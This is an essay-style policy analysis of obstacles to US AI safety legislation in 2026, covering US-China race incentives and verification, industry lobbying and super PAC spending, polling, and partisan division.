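This is a problem of trust as well as competition. Suppose a country gains *B* by holding back if its rival does too, because both avoid a dangerous race. If the rival keeps going, the country that held back loses *C*. If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worthwhile when

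$$qB > (1-q)C \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If *C* is three times *B*, a country needs to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. American legislators who put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 percent would vote to keep racing, even if the race frightened them. Chinese officials would then have less reason to expect American restraint, so they would race too and confirm the Americans' doubts. This could happen even if both countries preferred a joint slowdown.

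Verification lets each side check what the other is doing. It makes cheating less tempting, which raises *q*, and limits the damage from cheating, which lowers *C*. Suppose a country would discover a breach after three months instead of a year and could then resume its own work. If this cut its loss by three quarters, the 75 percent threshold would drop to 43 percent, and the legislators who saw a 60 percent chance that China would comply would choose restraint.

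Arms control has worked better with inspections than without them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's sites and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. AI is harder to inspect than missiles but easier than biological weapons. Inspectors could find large data centres and count their chips, but would have more trouble establishing what the chips were computing. Software is also much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

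The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Gallego wants a ban on AI that trains itself and an arms-control-style agreement with China and Russia. Hickenlooper instead wants to race China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and aircraft, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026). Doing both is plausible with reporting rules and audits, which need not slow a company much, but it does not answer the objection to a long pause.

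Official contacts in late 2026 gave supporters of an agreement a starting point. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. These contacts may make restraint seem a little more likely, but neither side announced a way to verify the other's restraint.

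### Lobbying and campaign money

A new AI rule could cost a few companies a lot, while its benefits would be spread over everyone. The companies therefore have more reason to pay for lobbyists than any individual voter does. They also have information that officials need, so officials have good reason to meet them.

In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week, and industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in its AI meetings. Google and its AI division, DeepMind, had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total, none of them with ControlAI.

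The count is good evidence about access to ministers but weak evidence about why Britain has no AI law. It leaves out special advisers, MPs and informal contacts, so the real total is higher. It is also an unfair comparison with ControlAI, which concentrated on MPs rather than ministers, and the people who made it have ties to the campaign. Ministers are supposed to hear from the businesses they may regulate, so a meeting is not evidence of undue influence. The count also does not separate meetings about safety laws from those about investment or public services.

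In the United States, companies and their investors can also spend on elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has substantial funding from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

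The clearest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

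In November two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on any competitive general election race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The result is weak evidence of a backlash against AI money, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere and most Republicans supported by either network lost.

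Overall success rates are even less informative, because most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry uses such races to improve its record. Its main super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. In White's first count of the results, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the side supported by crypto or AI money had lost nine of 12 competitive races. About two thirds of that $250 million came from crypto groups, so those losses are weak evidence about AI money.

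Campaign money can also frighten politicians it never targets. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill. Nobody can count the bills that members never introduced, but the fear did not stop everyone. The FRONTIER Act and the kill-switch bill appeared a month after Bores lost, with sponsors from both parties. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

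Advocates countered their opponents' spending with their own, which gave candidates like Bores some protection. But relying on Anthropic for funding makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to rebut.

### What voters want and what they vote on

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

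A politician can safely ignore a popular demand if few people would change their vote over it. Suppose 91 percent of voters want safeguards and 2 percent of them would switch their vote because of the issue. A member who does nothing loses at most 1.8 points, which could decide a close race but would not matter in a safe seat.

Voters seem to be giving AI more weight. In NBC's exit poll in November, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects. Three quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, and voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres. Voting against a data centre because of electricity bills does not show support for a law on superintelligence. People can also name several "major" factors, so the poll cannot show how many would have voted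 differently.

Public support for restricting AI is linked to trust in institutions as well as fear of AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. A voter who fears AI but trusts neither the companies nor Washington may hesitate to support a new regulator. The survey is old, and the analysis shows only correlations.

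Campaigners try to pressure politicians by organising letters and calls. ControlAI's mailing list has about 150,000 American subscribers, or roughly 350 in an average House district of more than 750,000 people. That many callers could keep a member's office busy for a week, but few members would fear losing their seats over so small a group.

### Whether the parties are hardening

In the surveys of local officials, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether government should regulate AI fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023. National leaders have since moved apart. In September 2026 Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", while Schumer accused his administration of looking the other way. In his letter, Hickenlooper presents a select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Pew reported the same September that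 Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs.

Many Republicans still disagreed with Trump. Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk, and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted regulation to start with the industry. Michigan is a swing state and Tillis was retiring, so both men were freer than most to disagree with Trump.

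Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Party leaders had taken opposite sides, and many voters followed them. National leaders have begun to split over AI in the same way, but the bipartisan bills suggest that ordinary legislators have not yet divided as clearly along party lines.

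Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Hickenlooper expects them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even voting together, those 56 would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. Basu thinks consensus on federal regulation is almost unimaginable before early 2029, when Trump's term ends. An advocate who helps Democrats use AI as an issue against Republicans may therefore gain attention now but lose the votes needed for a law.

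### Which obstacles come from uncertainty

Most of these obstacles would hinder a law on any subject. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, who listed Congress's failures on election security and the budget before asking, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" If Congress often fails to pass laws that most members want, its failure on AI is weak evidence that the warnings were unpersuasive.

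An uncertain forecast makes the ordinary obstacles worse.

| Obstacle | Would it block other laws? | What uncertainty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Little time and staff | Yes | No agreed date by which Congress must act |
| Leaders and rival committees | Yes | A respectable reason to wait |
| No agreed remedy | Often | People prepare for different dangers |
| Competition with China | Laws that might slow an important industry | Doubt about whether winning would be safe |
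| Lobbying and campaign money | Yes | Companies control much of the evidence |
| Voters' other priorities | Yes | No victims of the predicted disaster to demand a law |

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. In 2008 that moment came when share prices fell, and Congress could still repair much of the damage. Congress might not be able to repair the damage after a loss of control over AI. Smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can create some of that urgency, but members can reasonably note that people regained control.

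The argument about China depends on uncertainty more than it seems to. If both governments were sure that a superintelligence would escape human control, neither would expect to gain by building it first. Evidence of danger would therefore weaken the case for racing if Chinese officials believed it too, but evidence that AI is merely advancing fast could strengthen that case by making the benefits of winning look larger and closer.
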